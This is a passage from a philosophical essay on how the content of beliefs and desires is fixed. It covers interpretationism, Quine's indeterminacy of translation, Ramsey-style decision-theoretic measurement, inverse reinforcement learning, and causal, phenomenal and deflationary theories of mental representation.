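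To take what Dennett called the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act on them. People predict a chess computer's next move this way by looking for a good move, without knowing anything about its circuits. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a true believer, and that the best interpretation is the one that predicts best. *Radical Ascent* notes that, on the instrumentalist view he often seemed to hold, no discovery about the mechanisms inside a well-behaved organism could show that it had no beliefs. Even a machine that looked up each response in an enormous table would apparently count as a believer.

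These differences affect how beliefs explain behaviour. For Lewis, Nora's belief can cause her to reach for the flask, just as a pain can cause her to cry out. For Dennett, attributing the belief to her describes a pattern in her behaviour that includes her reaching. He insisted that such patterns are real, and that someone who predicted every movement of her body from physics would miss them. But a pattern does not cause its own parts, so Dennett has more difficulty accounting for the ordinary thought that she reached for the flask because of what she believed.

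The three philosophers also disagreed about ties between interpretations. Dennett accepted that two interpretations could predict a person's behaviour equally well, and that no deeper fact would then decide between them. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Centigrade scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Lewis thought that some ties reflect real confusion in the person, and that any others would mean philosophers had not yet found all the principles of interpretation.

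### Gavagai

W. V. Quine gave the most famous argument that ties between interpretations are everywhere. In his 1960 book *Word and Object*, a linguist visits people whose language nobody has translated. A rabbit runs past and one of them says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit", and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" on other occasions. People agree when a rabbit is in view and disagree when there is none.

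Whenever a rabbit is in view, however, its undetached parts and a brief stage of its life are in view too, and "gavagai" could refer to any of these. Pointing does not help, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to find the local expression for "is the same as". The expression that seems to mean this might instead mean "belongs with", as two parts of one rabbit belong together. Quine argued that, with enough compensating changes of this kind, incompatible translations of the whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and he concluded that no translation is uniquely correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, this implies that we should give up the traditional understanding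 of meaning and reference.

The philosopher Gareth Evans replied that the linguist should look at how words combine. If "gavagai" meant "undetached rabbit part", people should agree to "white gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot, and presumably they would not. A defender of Quine can answer that the word for "white" might mean "part of something white". This keeps the odd translation of "gavagai" but requires an odd translation of the word for "white" too. Evans's reply therefore shows that the usual translation is simpler, but it does not explain why simplicity should make it correct.

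Quine's example may not be much of a problem for an interpretationist. A rabbit is in view exactly when an undetached part of one is in view, so both translations give the sentence "Gavagai" the same truth condition. It would be more damaging if two interpretations accounted for Nora's behaviour equally well but disagreed about whether she thinks her flask is full.

### Ramsey's measurement of belief

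Decision theory seemed to offer a way to exclude such ties, and the idea behind it comes from Frank Ramsey. His example of the chicken and the caterpillars linked one belief with one kind of action. In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) set out to measure how strongly a person believes something by how far she is prepared to act on it. He assumed that people do whatever they think most likely to get them what they want. He knew that psychologists had abandoned this theory but thought it was, like Newton's mechanics, close enough to the truth to be useful.

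In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads takes the road that he thinks is probably right, then sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The less sure he is, the further he will walk to ask. Let *r* be the value of reaching the right place, *w* the value of reaching the wrong one, and *c* the cost of the longest detour he would just be willing to make. Ramsey showed that the traveller's degree of belief that he is on the right road is

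1 − *c* / (*r* − *w*)

If the right place is worth 10 to him, the wrong one is worth 0 and the longest detour he would accept reduces the value of the trip by 2, his degree of belief is 0.8. If the right place is worth only 4, the same detour implies a degree of belief of 0.5. From the detour we can infer only the product of his doubt and the difference in value between the two places. To separate the two, Ramsey needed to measure what things are worth to someone without already knowing how strongly they believe anything.

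Ramsey started with a proposition that the person does not care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. An example is that a certain coin has landed heads. Suppose Nora would rather sleep in a hut than in a tent. If she does not mind whether she gets the hut on heads and the tent on tails or the other way round, she believes to degree one half that the coin has landed heads.

Ramsey can then use the coin to compare differences in value. Suppose Nora is indifferent between two bets. One gives her outcome A on heads and D on tails, and the other gives her B on heads and C on tails. Then A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. Enough such comparisons produce a numerical scale of value with an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale.

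Ramsey could use this scale to measure other beliefs. Suppose Nora is indifferent between an outcome worth 7 for certain and an option worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it does not. Her degree of belief that it will rain is 7/10. In general, if she is indifferent between an outcome worth *a* for certain and an option worth *b* if it rains and *c* if it does not, her degree of belief is (*a* − *c*) / (*b* − *c*).

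This last step requires values in the rain and values in dry weather to be on a common scale. Ramsey assumed that the method would give the same answer whichever outcomes it used, and that for any value there is both a rainy possible world and a dry one with that value. His outcomes were entire worlds, and he imagined persuading the person that he had the power of the Almighty to deliver them. He could then ask her to choose between a rainy world and a dry one. Ordinary interpreters only see people choose what to do about the weather. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory based on choices between acts. Theorists usually get a unique set of probabilities from it by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever the state of the world.

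### The umbrella

Without that assumption, choices do not determine a unique set of beliefs. In decision theory, the expected value of an act is the sum, over the possible states of the world, of each state's probability multiplied by the value of the act's outcome in that state:

V(act) = Σ P(state) × U(act, state)

Choose any positive factor *k* for each state. Multiply each state's probability by its factor, and then divide all the results by their total, K, so that the new probabilities add up to one. Divide the value of every outcome in a state by that state's factor. In each term of the sum, the factor cancels:

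[*k* × P / K] × [U / *k*] = P × U / K

Every act's expected value is therefore its old value divided by K. Since K is the same for every act, the order of the acts does not change, and an agent with the new beliefs and desires would make the same choices.

For example, Molly takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry. The table gives two interpretations of her and, for each, what she gains or loses by taking the umbrella instead of leaving it at home.

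| | Probability of rain | Gain if wet | Loss if dry | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First interpretation | 0.2 | 8 | 1 | 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Second interpretation | 0.8 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 |

On the first interpretation, Molly thinks it will probably stay dry but hates getting soaked. On the second, she thinks it will probably rain and does not much mind if it does, but finds it a great nuisance to carry an umbrella in dry weather. The factor is 4 for rain and 1/4 for dry weather, and K is 1. The interpretations differ on whether she expects rain, and so on whether she is right on a dry day.

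Offering Molly a bet does not help us choose between the two interpretations. Suppose she would gain 3 units of value if it rains and lose 1 if it stays dry. On the first interpretation, the bet's expected value is 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1, or −0.2. On the second, winnings are worth a quarter as much in the rain and losses matter four times as much in dry weather, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 4, which is also −0.2, and she declines the bet on either interpretation.

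The value of money often depends on the state of the world, although it would be strange for money to lose three quarters of its value whenever it rained. A patient may refuse to bet on her own death during an operation, even at excellent odds, because she could not spend the winnings. Her refusal doesn't show that she is confident of surviving. The assumption of constant values is therefore a substantive claim about what someone cares about, and the interpreter can't verify it by watching more choices of the same kind.

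Elliott stresses that Lewis's theory also takes account of how people would behave if they received different evidence. Karl may be afraid of clowns even if no circus ever comes to town, because he would run away if he saw a clown. This rules out many interpretations, but not the second interpretation of Molly. Suppose she hears a forecast that is twice as likely on wet days as on dry ones. Her probability of rain rises from 0.2 to 1/3 on the first interpretation and from 0.8 to 8/9 on the second. The expected gain from the umbrella becomes 2 on the first and 4/3 on the second. The expected gains of all her other options differ by the same factor, so she still makes the same choices. As long as each piece of evidence supports rain equally strongly on both interpretations, they will predict the same choices after any sequence of forecasts.

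### The price of a unique answer

Lewis and Davidson both relied on a different version of decision theory, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey published in 1965. In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences about which propositions are true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this theory leaves a similar gap, because in general these preferences determine only the products of probabilities and values. In their example, a woman called Karla considers two possibilities: that it will snow in London in December 2020 and she will have a successful career, and that it will snow in Copenhagen that month and she will have a successful career. She may well think the second more likely, but two sets of probabilities can fit all her preferences and still disagree about which possibility is more likely.

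For Davidson, this affects meaning as well as belief. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true if she gives it a probability above one half. If one set of probabilities gives two of her sentences 0.6 and 0.4, and another reverses those values, an interpreter cannot tell which of the two she holds true. Under the principle of charity, the interpreter translates her sentences so that the ones she holds true come out true as far as possible, so the two sets of probabilities will lead to different translations.

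Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find a problem with each existing way to close the gap. Savage's theory requires preferences about acts that would have the same outcome in every possible state. If Karla thinks a meteorite might wipe out humanity, she would need a preference about an act that leads to the same outcome whether or not that happens. A later version needs only two such acts, but even two seem impossible. Another proposal adds facts about which propositions an agent thinks more likely, but these are among the facts the interpreter was trying to discover. A third adds preferences about conditional statements. Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if there is chicken to learning that there will be beer if there is beef. An interpreter can offer her either meal, but no choice would reveal a preference between the two conditionals.

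Elliott would reply that Lewis never depended on a theorem of this kind. Lewis argued that fit with evidence and behaviour leaves the contents of people's beliefs badly underdetermined, and Elliott, in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends that conclusion against philosophers who think Ramsey and Savage refuted it. Lewis also required people to be only roughly rational. This lets his theory apply to ordinary agents, but it creates more ties, because more interpretations fit roughly than exactly. His theory therefore needs further principles.

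### Goals and ways of planning

In all the rival interpretations so far, the agent is good at getting what she wants. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so an interpreter also has to work out how they turn their goals into actions. Computer scientists face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. They usually describe the behaviour as a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and the goals as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation.

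Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add a planner, which is whatever turns a reward function into a policy. An interpretation is then a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. The result already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so more observation would not help.

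An assistant that tries to serve someone's goals could therefore fail badly. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best possible result for those goals. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret for some compatible reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible for any behaviour and any reward function.

Preferring simple interpretations, as scientists prefer simple theories, does not exclude the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an interpretation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any interpretation that fits a policy can be used to compute that policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy. Three absurd interpretations are almost as simple as the policy. In the first, the agent wants nothing and follows the policy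 anyway. In the second, she wants at each moment only to do what the policy requires, and does it because she wants to. In the third, she wants to avoid doing what the policy requires, and always chooses the worst option by her own standards.

A sensible interpretation also has an opposite that is almost as simple. If Nora wants to relieve her thirst and plans well, her behaviour fits equally well with wanting to stay thirsty and planning as badly as possible. A programmer could turn one interpretation into the other just by adding two minus signs.

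These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, but one could invent a language in which the sensible interpretation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible interpretations are considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible interpretation would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number influences what someone will pay for chocolate, and why it has less influence on what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is rational. Even if this argument failed, we could not use simplicity to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

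In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how much an observer can learn by assuming a particular kind of planner. They describe exactly which reward functions remain possible under the most common assumptions, such as that people choose the best option or that they choose better options more often. Usually several remain. They also derive conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from each assumption before the inferred reward becomes wrong. They think no realistic model of human planning will ever be completely accurate, so it matters whether a small error about planning leads to a small or a large error about goals. They cite experiments in which wrong models of planning caused large errors about rewards, and better models reduced them.

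Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they conclude that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. On one measure they criticise, a mouse in a maze has the goal of reaching some cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements well. They ask whether its goal is this piece of cheese or any cheese, and whether it is to eat the cheese now or just to secure it. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole. If every path ends there, random wandering is as good a way to reach it as any other, so behaviour can't show whether the mouse was trying to get there.

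This conclusion seems too strong for some of their examples. An experimenter could replace the cheese with a fresh piece, or delay the mouse's meal, and see what the mouse does. In other cases, nothing the mouse could do would distinguish the candidate goals, so no measure based only on behaviour will settle which goal it has. Those cases resemble the problem of what the frog's state represents.

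### Natural properties and reasonable people

Interpretationists have several replies. The absurd planners are the easiest to exclude, because desires normally lead people to pursue what they want. A state that made Nora avoid something at every opportunity would not be a desire for it. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, one about goals or rationality that nobody could learn from observation alone. They infer that people must share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's goals. An interpretationist can accept this and add that the assumption is part of what "desire" means.

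But assuming that Nora is rational does not exclude the interpretation on which she wants only to do exactly what she does, because that interpretation makes her perfectly rational. To exclude it, Lewis needs principles about what people can want or believe, which he called principles of humanity. Elliott explains that, under these principles, a basic craving for a saucer of mud is unintelligible.

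One of these principles favours natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. Being green is more natural than being grue. Something is grue if it is green and someone first examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Lewis thought that, other things being equal, we should not interpret people as expecting emeralds to be grue. This principle may help with "gavagai", if being a rabbit is more natural than being an undetached part of one. It also counts against interpreting people as wanting to follow their own policies, since the actions that make up a policy usually have little else in common. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure could not do this, because it applied to the planner and the goal together, so a trivial planner could offset an elaborate goal.

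Natural properties do not help us choose between the two interpretations of Molly, though. Both give her attitudes towards rain, getting wet and carrying an umbrella, and they differ only in the numbers they assign. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that one set of probabilities need not be more natural than another.

Another reply depends on what Molly has reason to think. The philosopher J. R. G. Williams argues that the best interpretation makes an agent as substantively rational as possible, meaning that her beliefs and desires fit together and respond well to reasons. He had earlier described "bubble interpretations", on which someone gives almost no credence to anything outside her immediate surroundings and does not care what happens beyond them. Such a person could be consistent and act just as ordinary people do, but her beliefs would be unreasonable.

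On this view, if Molly has seen a clear sky and heard a good forecast, the first interpretation is better, because a probability of 0.8 would be a poor response to her evidence. People ordinarily interpret each other this way, and it often gives a clear answer, but it works less well when the evidence is mixed. If reasonable people could put the probability of rain anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5 and dislike getting wet to different degrees, many combinations of belief and desire will fit her choices equally well. Hattiangadi has argued in a separate paper that Williams's proposal still leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined.

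The reply also risks making people seem more reasonable than they are. Suppose Molly superstitiously expects rain because she has just washed her car. An interpreter might instead take her to think rain unlikely but to strongly dislike getting wet. This interpretation makes her seem more sensible and may fit her behaviour equally well, but it is false. Asking her might help, but only if the interpreter already understands her answer. Williams can say that no interpretation should be judged by one choice, and that her superstition will show in other choices. But the calculation with the factor *k* covers all her choices between acts that do not affect the weather, so the superstition need not show in any of them.

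Williams (2023), in *Affect, desire and interpretation*, adds facts about how pleasant or unpleasant things feel, to explain how one person's desire can be stronger than another's. These facts might also help with Molly. If getting soaked makes her miserable, that supports the first interpretation independently of what she chooses. An interpretationist who uses such facts has to accept that behaviour is not the only basis for content.

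### Evidence from inside

Another option is to look inside the agent. Two people may use different processes to make the same choices, and *Realism and representations in decision theory* makes a similar point about decision theories that predict the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If Molly's brain has one state that changes with the clouds and another that changes with how unpleasant her last soaking was, we can reasonably treat the first as a belief about rain and the second as part of a desire to stay dry. Lewis can use this evidence, since he thought that beliefs and desires were inner states. Looking inside could also show that an agent has no separate goals at all, as in the interpretation on which Molly wants nothing and simply follows her policy.

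When two interpretations fit a system's behaviour equally well, examining its internal states does not always settle which is right. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that telling a coarse goal from a finer one is just as hard from internal states as from behaviour. For example, a tennis player might want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin, and a method that looks for goals inside the player still has to distinguish the two.

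It is also difficult to determine which probability a state represents. Suppose neuroscientists can measure the strength of the state that changes with the clouds. They might read a certain strength as a probability of 0.2, in line with the first interpretation of Molly. But they could also read it as 0.8 if they multiplied the odds of rain by 16 for every strength and adjusted the desires they attribute to her to match. Both readings describe the same mechanism and the same changes in response to evidence.

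A natural way to choose is to check how often it rains. If rain follows on about one in five of the days when the state has that strength, 0.2 seems the better reading. This assumes that her degrees of belief normally match the frequencies of events. That assumption is a form of charity, and it fails for a habitual pessimist. In that case, the interpreter could ask what strength the state is supposed to have on such days, given how learning or selection shaped it. The content of her belief would then depend on the state's function, as it does in teleosemantics.

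## Rival accounts: meaning fixed by causes, experience or a theorist's purposes

Interpretationists start from what Nora does and would do, but other philosophers never thought behaviour was the right starting point. Suppose Nora looks up from the trail, thinks that a cloud is shaped like a heron, and forgets it a second later. Her thought was about a heron, even though it didn't lead her to do anything.

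An action-based theorist can reply that Nora would have said "heron" if Ben had asked. In *Whimsical Desires*, Milligan shows a problem with such replies when they are made about desires. If we allow very broad circumstances to trigger a disposition, anyone with a desire trivially has a disposition to fulfil it, since people would bring about what they want if they could. Nora's thought also seems to explain why she would have said "heron", rather than the other way round.

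Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, attacks what he calls concept pragmatism, the view that having the concept of a dog consists in being able to sort dogs from other things or to draw certain inferences about them. For Fodor, to have the concept is to be able to think about dogs as dogs. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone can sort them correctly by thinking of them as Granny's favourites, without thinking of them as dogs. A pragmatist can answer that the two ways of sorting would give different results if Granny switched to cats. Colin McGinn objects in *Fodor on Concept Possession* that an ability to think is still an ability, so he counts Fodor's view as another form of pragmatism. McGinn compares having a concept to having legs, which a paralysed person has without being able to walk.

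### What causes a thought

Fodor still had to explain what makes a thought a thought about dogs. Like Dennis Stampe and Fred Dretske, he appealed to causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the modern debate to a 1977 paper in which Stampe considered a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin called Trudy. The picture resembles both sisters equally, but it is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

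Dretske added the idea of information in 1981. Twelve rings in a stump indicate that the tree was twelve years old, and a brain state, A, might similarly indicate apples if apples reliably cause it. On a purely causal theory, A could mean "apple" even if it had no effects. Nora and Ben could share the concept of an apple however much their other beliefs differed, which removes the threat of holism.

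A thought can be wrong about a fruit in a way that tree rings cannot be wrong about a tree's age. Suppose a cook mistakes an oddly shaped pear for an apple. The pear has caused A, so A could mean "apple or apple-like pear", and the disjunction problem arises again. Causal theorists differ mainly in how they try to solve this problem.

Stampe appealed to normal conditions. In good light and at close range, perhaps only apples cause A, so A means "apple". But this does not explain why A does not mean "apple in good light at close range" instead, or why its meaning in good light should carry over to bad light, where A might just as well mean "apple or pear". Dretske appealed to learning. A teacher trains the cook until A responds to apples alone, and whatever triggers A by mistake after that does not affect its meaning. Fodor pointed out that if someone had shown the cook an apple-like pear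 on the last day of training, it would have triggered A. The training therefore fits "apple or apple-like pear" equally well, unless we appeal to what the teacher had in mind.

Fodor's own solution, which he called asymmetric dependence, compares the causal connections with each other. A means "apple" if it meets these conditions:

- It is a law that apples cause A.
- Whatever else causes A does so only because apples do, but apples do not cause A only because those other things do.
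- The dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

The pear triggers A only because the cook mistakes it for an apple. If apples stopped triggering A, the pear would too. But if the cook learned to recognise such pears, apples would still trigger A, so the pear's link to A depends on the apples' link and not the reverse. The same reasoning covers someone who thinks of apples when asked what goes into a strudel. The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, where a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean "food".

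Several kinds of cause do not fit this pattern. A well-placed electrode could presumably produce A whether or not apples did. Light is a harder case, because apples affect the eye only through patterns of light. If one pattern were the only route from apples to A, breaking the link between that pattern and A would stop apples from causing A. Changing how apples look would also stop them, but the pattern would still cause A. So on this theory A should mean the pattern of light. If there are many routes, through sight, smell and touch, no one connection supports all the others, and A seems to mean nothing. The theory also fails for things nobody can tell apart. Jewellers once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. As long as the two were indistinguishable, neither could stop causing thoughts of jade unless the other did too.

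The most serious worry is about why pears should be able to produce A only because apples can. A is a pattern of neural firing, and many things can make neurons fire. The obvious answer is that the cook takes the pear for an apple, but that answer relies on the content that Fodor wanted to explain.

In 1999 Robert Rupert proposed a simpler test, for thoughts about natural kinds only. A mental state means the kind that produces it in the highest proportion of the thinker's encounters with that kind. If one kind has produced the state in four of six encounters, another in three of three and a third in one of four, the state means the second kind, even though the first has caused it more often. The test rules out the electrode because most people never encounter one. But a child who knows pigs mainly from picture books may think of a pig more reliably on hearing "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?"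 than on meeting a pig, and the test would then imply that the thought is about the question.

Causal theories also have trouble explaining thoughts about things that cause nothing, such as numbers and unicorns. A thought of a unicorn may consist of simpler thoughts about horses and horns. For addition, causal theorists usually make the weaker claim that the right causes are enough for content but not necessary, which leaves room for something like inferential role. Angela Mendelovici's example of a state that means "intrinsically heavy" is harder for them to explain. Nothing has that property, since weight depends on gravity, so no cause could show what the thought means. But someone who thinks a rock has it may wrongly infer that the rock would be just as hard to lift on the moon, and this inference shows the thought's meaning.

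Causal theorists can accept that inference and action sometimes determine content, but they deny that a state must have such effects to have content. Suppose apples cause state A in a cook, and a surgeon rewires A so that it makes the cook run away. A pure causal theorist would say that A still means "apple". Most action-based theorists would say that its content has changed, or will change as the new connection proves useful.

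### What it is like to think something

Other philosophers argue that neither causes nor effects give a thought one definite content. They draw on the problems about "gavagai" and "plus". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes a Martian who knows every physical fact about the Earth and still cannot tell whether we are thinking about rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. Nora's dispositions likewise fit many functions besides addition, yet it seems obvious to her that she means addition. If no physical fact settles the content of a thought, something else must, and these philosophers think it is conscious experience.

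Horgan and Tienson (2002) hold that there is something it is like to think a particular thought, just as there is something it is like to taste coffee. Their example is the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same either way, but Horgan and Tienson think the experience of understanding them differs. On this view, what it is like for Nora to think a thought makes it about rabbits or about addition, and what she is disposed to do follows from that.

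The contrast with action-based accounts is clearest for a brain in a vat that has always received its sensations from a computer. Defenders of this view say that if the brain has the same experiences as someone on a beach, it falsely believes that it is on a beach. On Shojaeenejad's version of success semantics, the brain's simplest thoughts are about features of the program.

John Searle reached a similar position by another route. We always represent a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane, for example, can think of the same man as Superman or as Clark Kent. Searle argued that only consciousness could determine which way someone was representing a thing, and that no unconscious fact about the brain or behaviour could. People still believe that Paris is in France while they are asleep, so he treated unconscious beliefs as dispositions to have conscious thoughts. His theory therefore uses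 dispositions too, but they are dispositions to have experiences, not to act.

Critics doubt that thoughts come with distinctive experiences of this kind. The philosopher Robert Wilson tested the idea on himself by thinking that George Bush was president, and images of a televised speech came to mind. He then doodled, walked about and had the same thought again, without any such experience. Other critics accept that the two readings of "Visiting relatives can be boring" feel different, but attribute the difference to mental images.

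Pautz, in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, grants for the sake of argument that such experiences exist and asks how they could select a content. He quotes Galen Strawson's answer, "It just can," and argues that the alternatives are not much better. Suppose that the experience of thinking that two plus two is four is a pattern of brain activity. We can imagine that pattern occurring without any connection to counting, seeing groups of objects or anything else that usually goes with arithmetic, or playing a role that would suit the thought that five plus five is ten. Pautz finds it absurd that the pattern would still be the thought that two plus two is four. If the experience consists instead in the role the pattern plays, then causes and effects determine content after all. *Horgan and Tienson on Phenomenology and Intentionality* contains a similar reply, that an experience can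 represent a crooked picture only because it plays the role that anything must play to represent one.

The argument from definite content also overlooks the possibility that content is a basic feature of the world that nothing else explains, or that ordinary sensory experience and dispositions are together enough to fix it, as Pautz believes. Nora's certainty that she means addition does not exclude these options. Pautz imagines people who lack any special experience of thinking but are otherwise exactly like us, with the same sensations and dispositions. They would insist just as firmly that their thoughts had definite contents. The objection to dispositions still stands, because this example doesn't show how a finite set of dispositions picks out addition, but the appeal to experience only restates that problem.

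### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan thinks it was a mistake to search for a relation that determines content. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2018), she accepts that the brain has inner states with real causal roles, which makes her a realist about vehicles, but she denies that anything in nature has to give these states their contents.

Consider what happens when Nora reaches for her flask. In a model that Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, takes from the neuroscientists Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, the brain computes where the hand is, in coordinates centred on the eye, and subtracts this from the position of the target:

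*X*(difference) = *X*(target) − *X*(hand)

It then works out how the joints must turn to reduce the difference to zero. A sailor who knew the way from port to his ship and from port to buried treasure could use the same subtraction to plot his course, so the mathematics is not specific to hands or flasks. To explain why the computation gets Nora her flask, the theorist adds facts about her surroundings, such as which inner states normally vary with the positions of nearby objects. Egan argues that this is already a full explanation. Saying that one of the states represents the flask's position is a gloss, which connects the mathematics with the ability the theorist set out to explain.

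The choice of gloss depends on the theorist's purpose. Someone interested in the frog's place in its pond may say that its state represents a fly, while someone interested in how its eyes work may prefer "small dark moving thing". For Egan, "fly" draws attention to the causes of the state and "frog food" to its effects, and neither is the uniquely correct content. Once a theorist has chosen "fly", the state misrepresents whenever it occurs without a fly. Egan bases her account on the explainer's interests, which were a problem for Blackburn's version of success semantics.

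Her view may sound like Dennett's, but she holds that the inner states have their causal roles whatever anyone says about them. She disagrees with action-based theorists about whether there is a further fact about content beyond these causal roles. She would accept their descriptions of how a state affects behaviour, and object only to the claim that those effects make one content correct. She also rejects the demand that content explain behaviour. In her view, the vehicles explain behaviour, and content summarises how they do so.

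Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, replies that even if we cannot say exactly what an animal's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing or that their content depends on our interests. Some attributions are plainly worse than others. Orlandi also asks why saying that someone believes it is raining picks out the state that leads them to take an umbrella and not one that makes them laugh uncontrollably. Egan can answer that the state normally varies with rain, which is a fact about the surroundings that her account keeps. This seems right, but in giving this answer she concedes that the facts rule out most contents, so only the few that remain are in dispute.

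It is also uncertain whether a theorist can keep the gloss out of the explanation. In response to *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan's summary of her 2025 book, a commenter objected that calling something a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan replied that theorists use content to describe what they want to explain, but that the explanation itself need not mention content. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, still find the two halves of her view "uneasy bedfellows". Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues that content has an explanatory role in the science itself.

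A problem arises when Egan extends her account from neuroscience to ordinary beliefs. A theorist's purposes are also mental states, and they are about something, such as how frogs catch flies. If they have content only relative to a gloss, somebody must have had a purpose in giving that gloss, and the regress that Ryder illustrated with the thermometer begins again. Egan could reply that no mental state, including the theorist's, needs to have content in any deeper sense. That would make her account consistent, but it would no longer explain why Nora's belief is about the flask, because on that view there is nothing to explain.

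### Combining causes and effects

Causal theories wrongly include the pear in a representation's content, and action-based theories wrongly include background conditions such as air pressure and gravity. Because these errors differ, requiring content to satisfy both kinds of theory might rule out both. Maloney (1994), in *Content*, proposed that a simple representation's content is determined by the overlap between what the representation correlates with and what it helps to control.

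The physicist Jochen Szangolies, who has also devised a theory of symbols that interpret themselves, suggested something similar in a 2016 comment on the blog Conscious Entities. Someone sees an apple and sets out to make applesauce. A pear that looked like an apple could have caused the same inner state, but it would not have made applesauce. Making applesauce also requires a working stove, which would not have caused that state. Only the apple is both enough to cause the state and necessary for the action to succeed. Szangolies hoped that the overlap between what could cause a state and what the action needs would contain "ideally, only one element", and added that the idea needed more work.

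It contains more than one element if we are allowed to combine conditions. If the cook looks at every fruit in good light, an apple always causes the state.

| Possible content | Enough to cause the state? | Necessary for applesauce? |
|---|---|---|
| An apple | Yes | Yes |
| An apple-like pear | Yes | No |
| A working stove | No | Yes |
| An apple or an apple-like pear | Yes | Yes |
| An apple and a working stove | Yes | Yes |

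Nobody can make applesauce without an apple, so nobody can make it without either an apple or an apple-like pear. And an apple in a kitchen with a working stove causes the state just as any other apple does. So neither of the unwanted contents has been ruled out. A content passes both tests if it covers every situation in which the action would succeed and no situation in which the state would fail to form. Only one content passes if the state forms in exactly the situations in which the action would succeed. But then the cook could never make a mistake by acting on the state, so the theory would leave no room for error.

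A natural repair is to require every part of the content to make a difference both to whether the state forms and to the result of the action it leads to. This excludes the stove, which makes no difference to whether the state forms, and the pear, which contributes nothing to the sauce. But the requirement may exclude too much. The frog's eye responds to something small, dark and moving, while its stomach needs something nutritious, and hardly any property matters to both. Similarly, the cook's eye responds to a colour and a shape, but these are not what turns into sauce.

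It seems better to look for whatever explains both the experience and the result of the action. Being an apple explains why the fruit looks as it does and why it cooks down to applesauce. Being water explains why Nora's flask sloshes and why drinking from it relieves her thirst. This version excludes the light that reaches the eye, gravity and air pressure. For the frog, it favours "fly", because being a fly explains both the dark moving shape and the meal.

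The answer still depends on what the agent does. A child who only throws apples would be just as successful with the pears, so her behaviour doesn't favour one over the other. Since undetached apple parts are present whenever an apple is, they explain the look of the fruit and the success of the sauce about as well as the apple does. To exclude them, the theorist needs a reason to prefer one explanation to another, such as one based on Lewis's natural properties. Egan would say the reason is our interest in apples.

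## Whether a symbol's meaning changes with its reader and over time

If a symbol's meaning depends on its effects, the same symbol can mean different things to different users. A cook and a child who only throws apples might be in the same inner state when they see an apple, but an action-based account could assign that state a different content in each of them. Such differences are often harmless. Paul Revere's two lanterns could have meant "by sea" to one group of riders and "by land" to another if the groups had agreed on different codes. The two meanings wouldn't conflict, because each is relative to a group's code.

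Szangolies, who suggested combining causes with effects, gives another example, a box with four switches and three lamps. A user enters two numbers from 0 to 3 in binary, using two switches for each, and reads the lamps as a third binary number. If "up" and "lit" stand for 1, the box adds the two numbers. If they stand for 0, the same box adds the two numbers and then adds 1. One user can correctly read a setting of the switches and lamps as 2 and 1 giving 3, while another correctly reads the same setting as 1 and 2 giving 4.

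Nobody has agreed on a code for the patterns in Nora's brain, though. Suppose the sloshing of her flask puts her brain into a certain state. In response, a planning mechanism leads her to walk past the stream without stopping for water, and a balance mechanism adjusts her steps for the shifting weight in her pack. If the flask holds lamp oil, the planning mechanism's response is a mistake, but the balance mechanism still keeps her upright. One could say that the state has a separate content for each mechanism, much as a signal can have separate contents for its sender and its receiver. But Nora herself seems to be wrong about what is in her flask. To say so, we need a reason to define what she thinks by the planning mechanism's response rather than the balance mechanism's.

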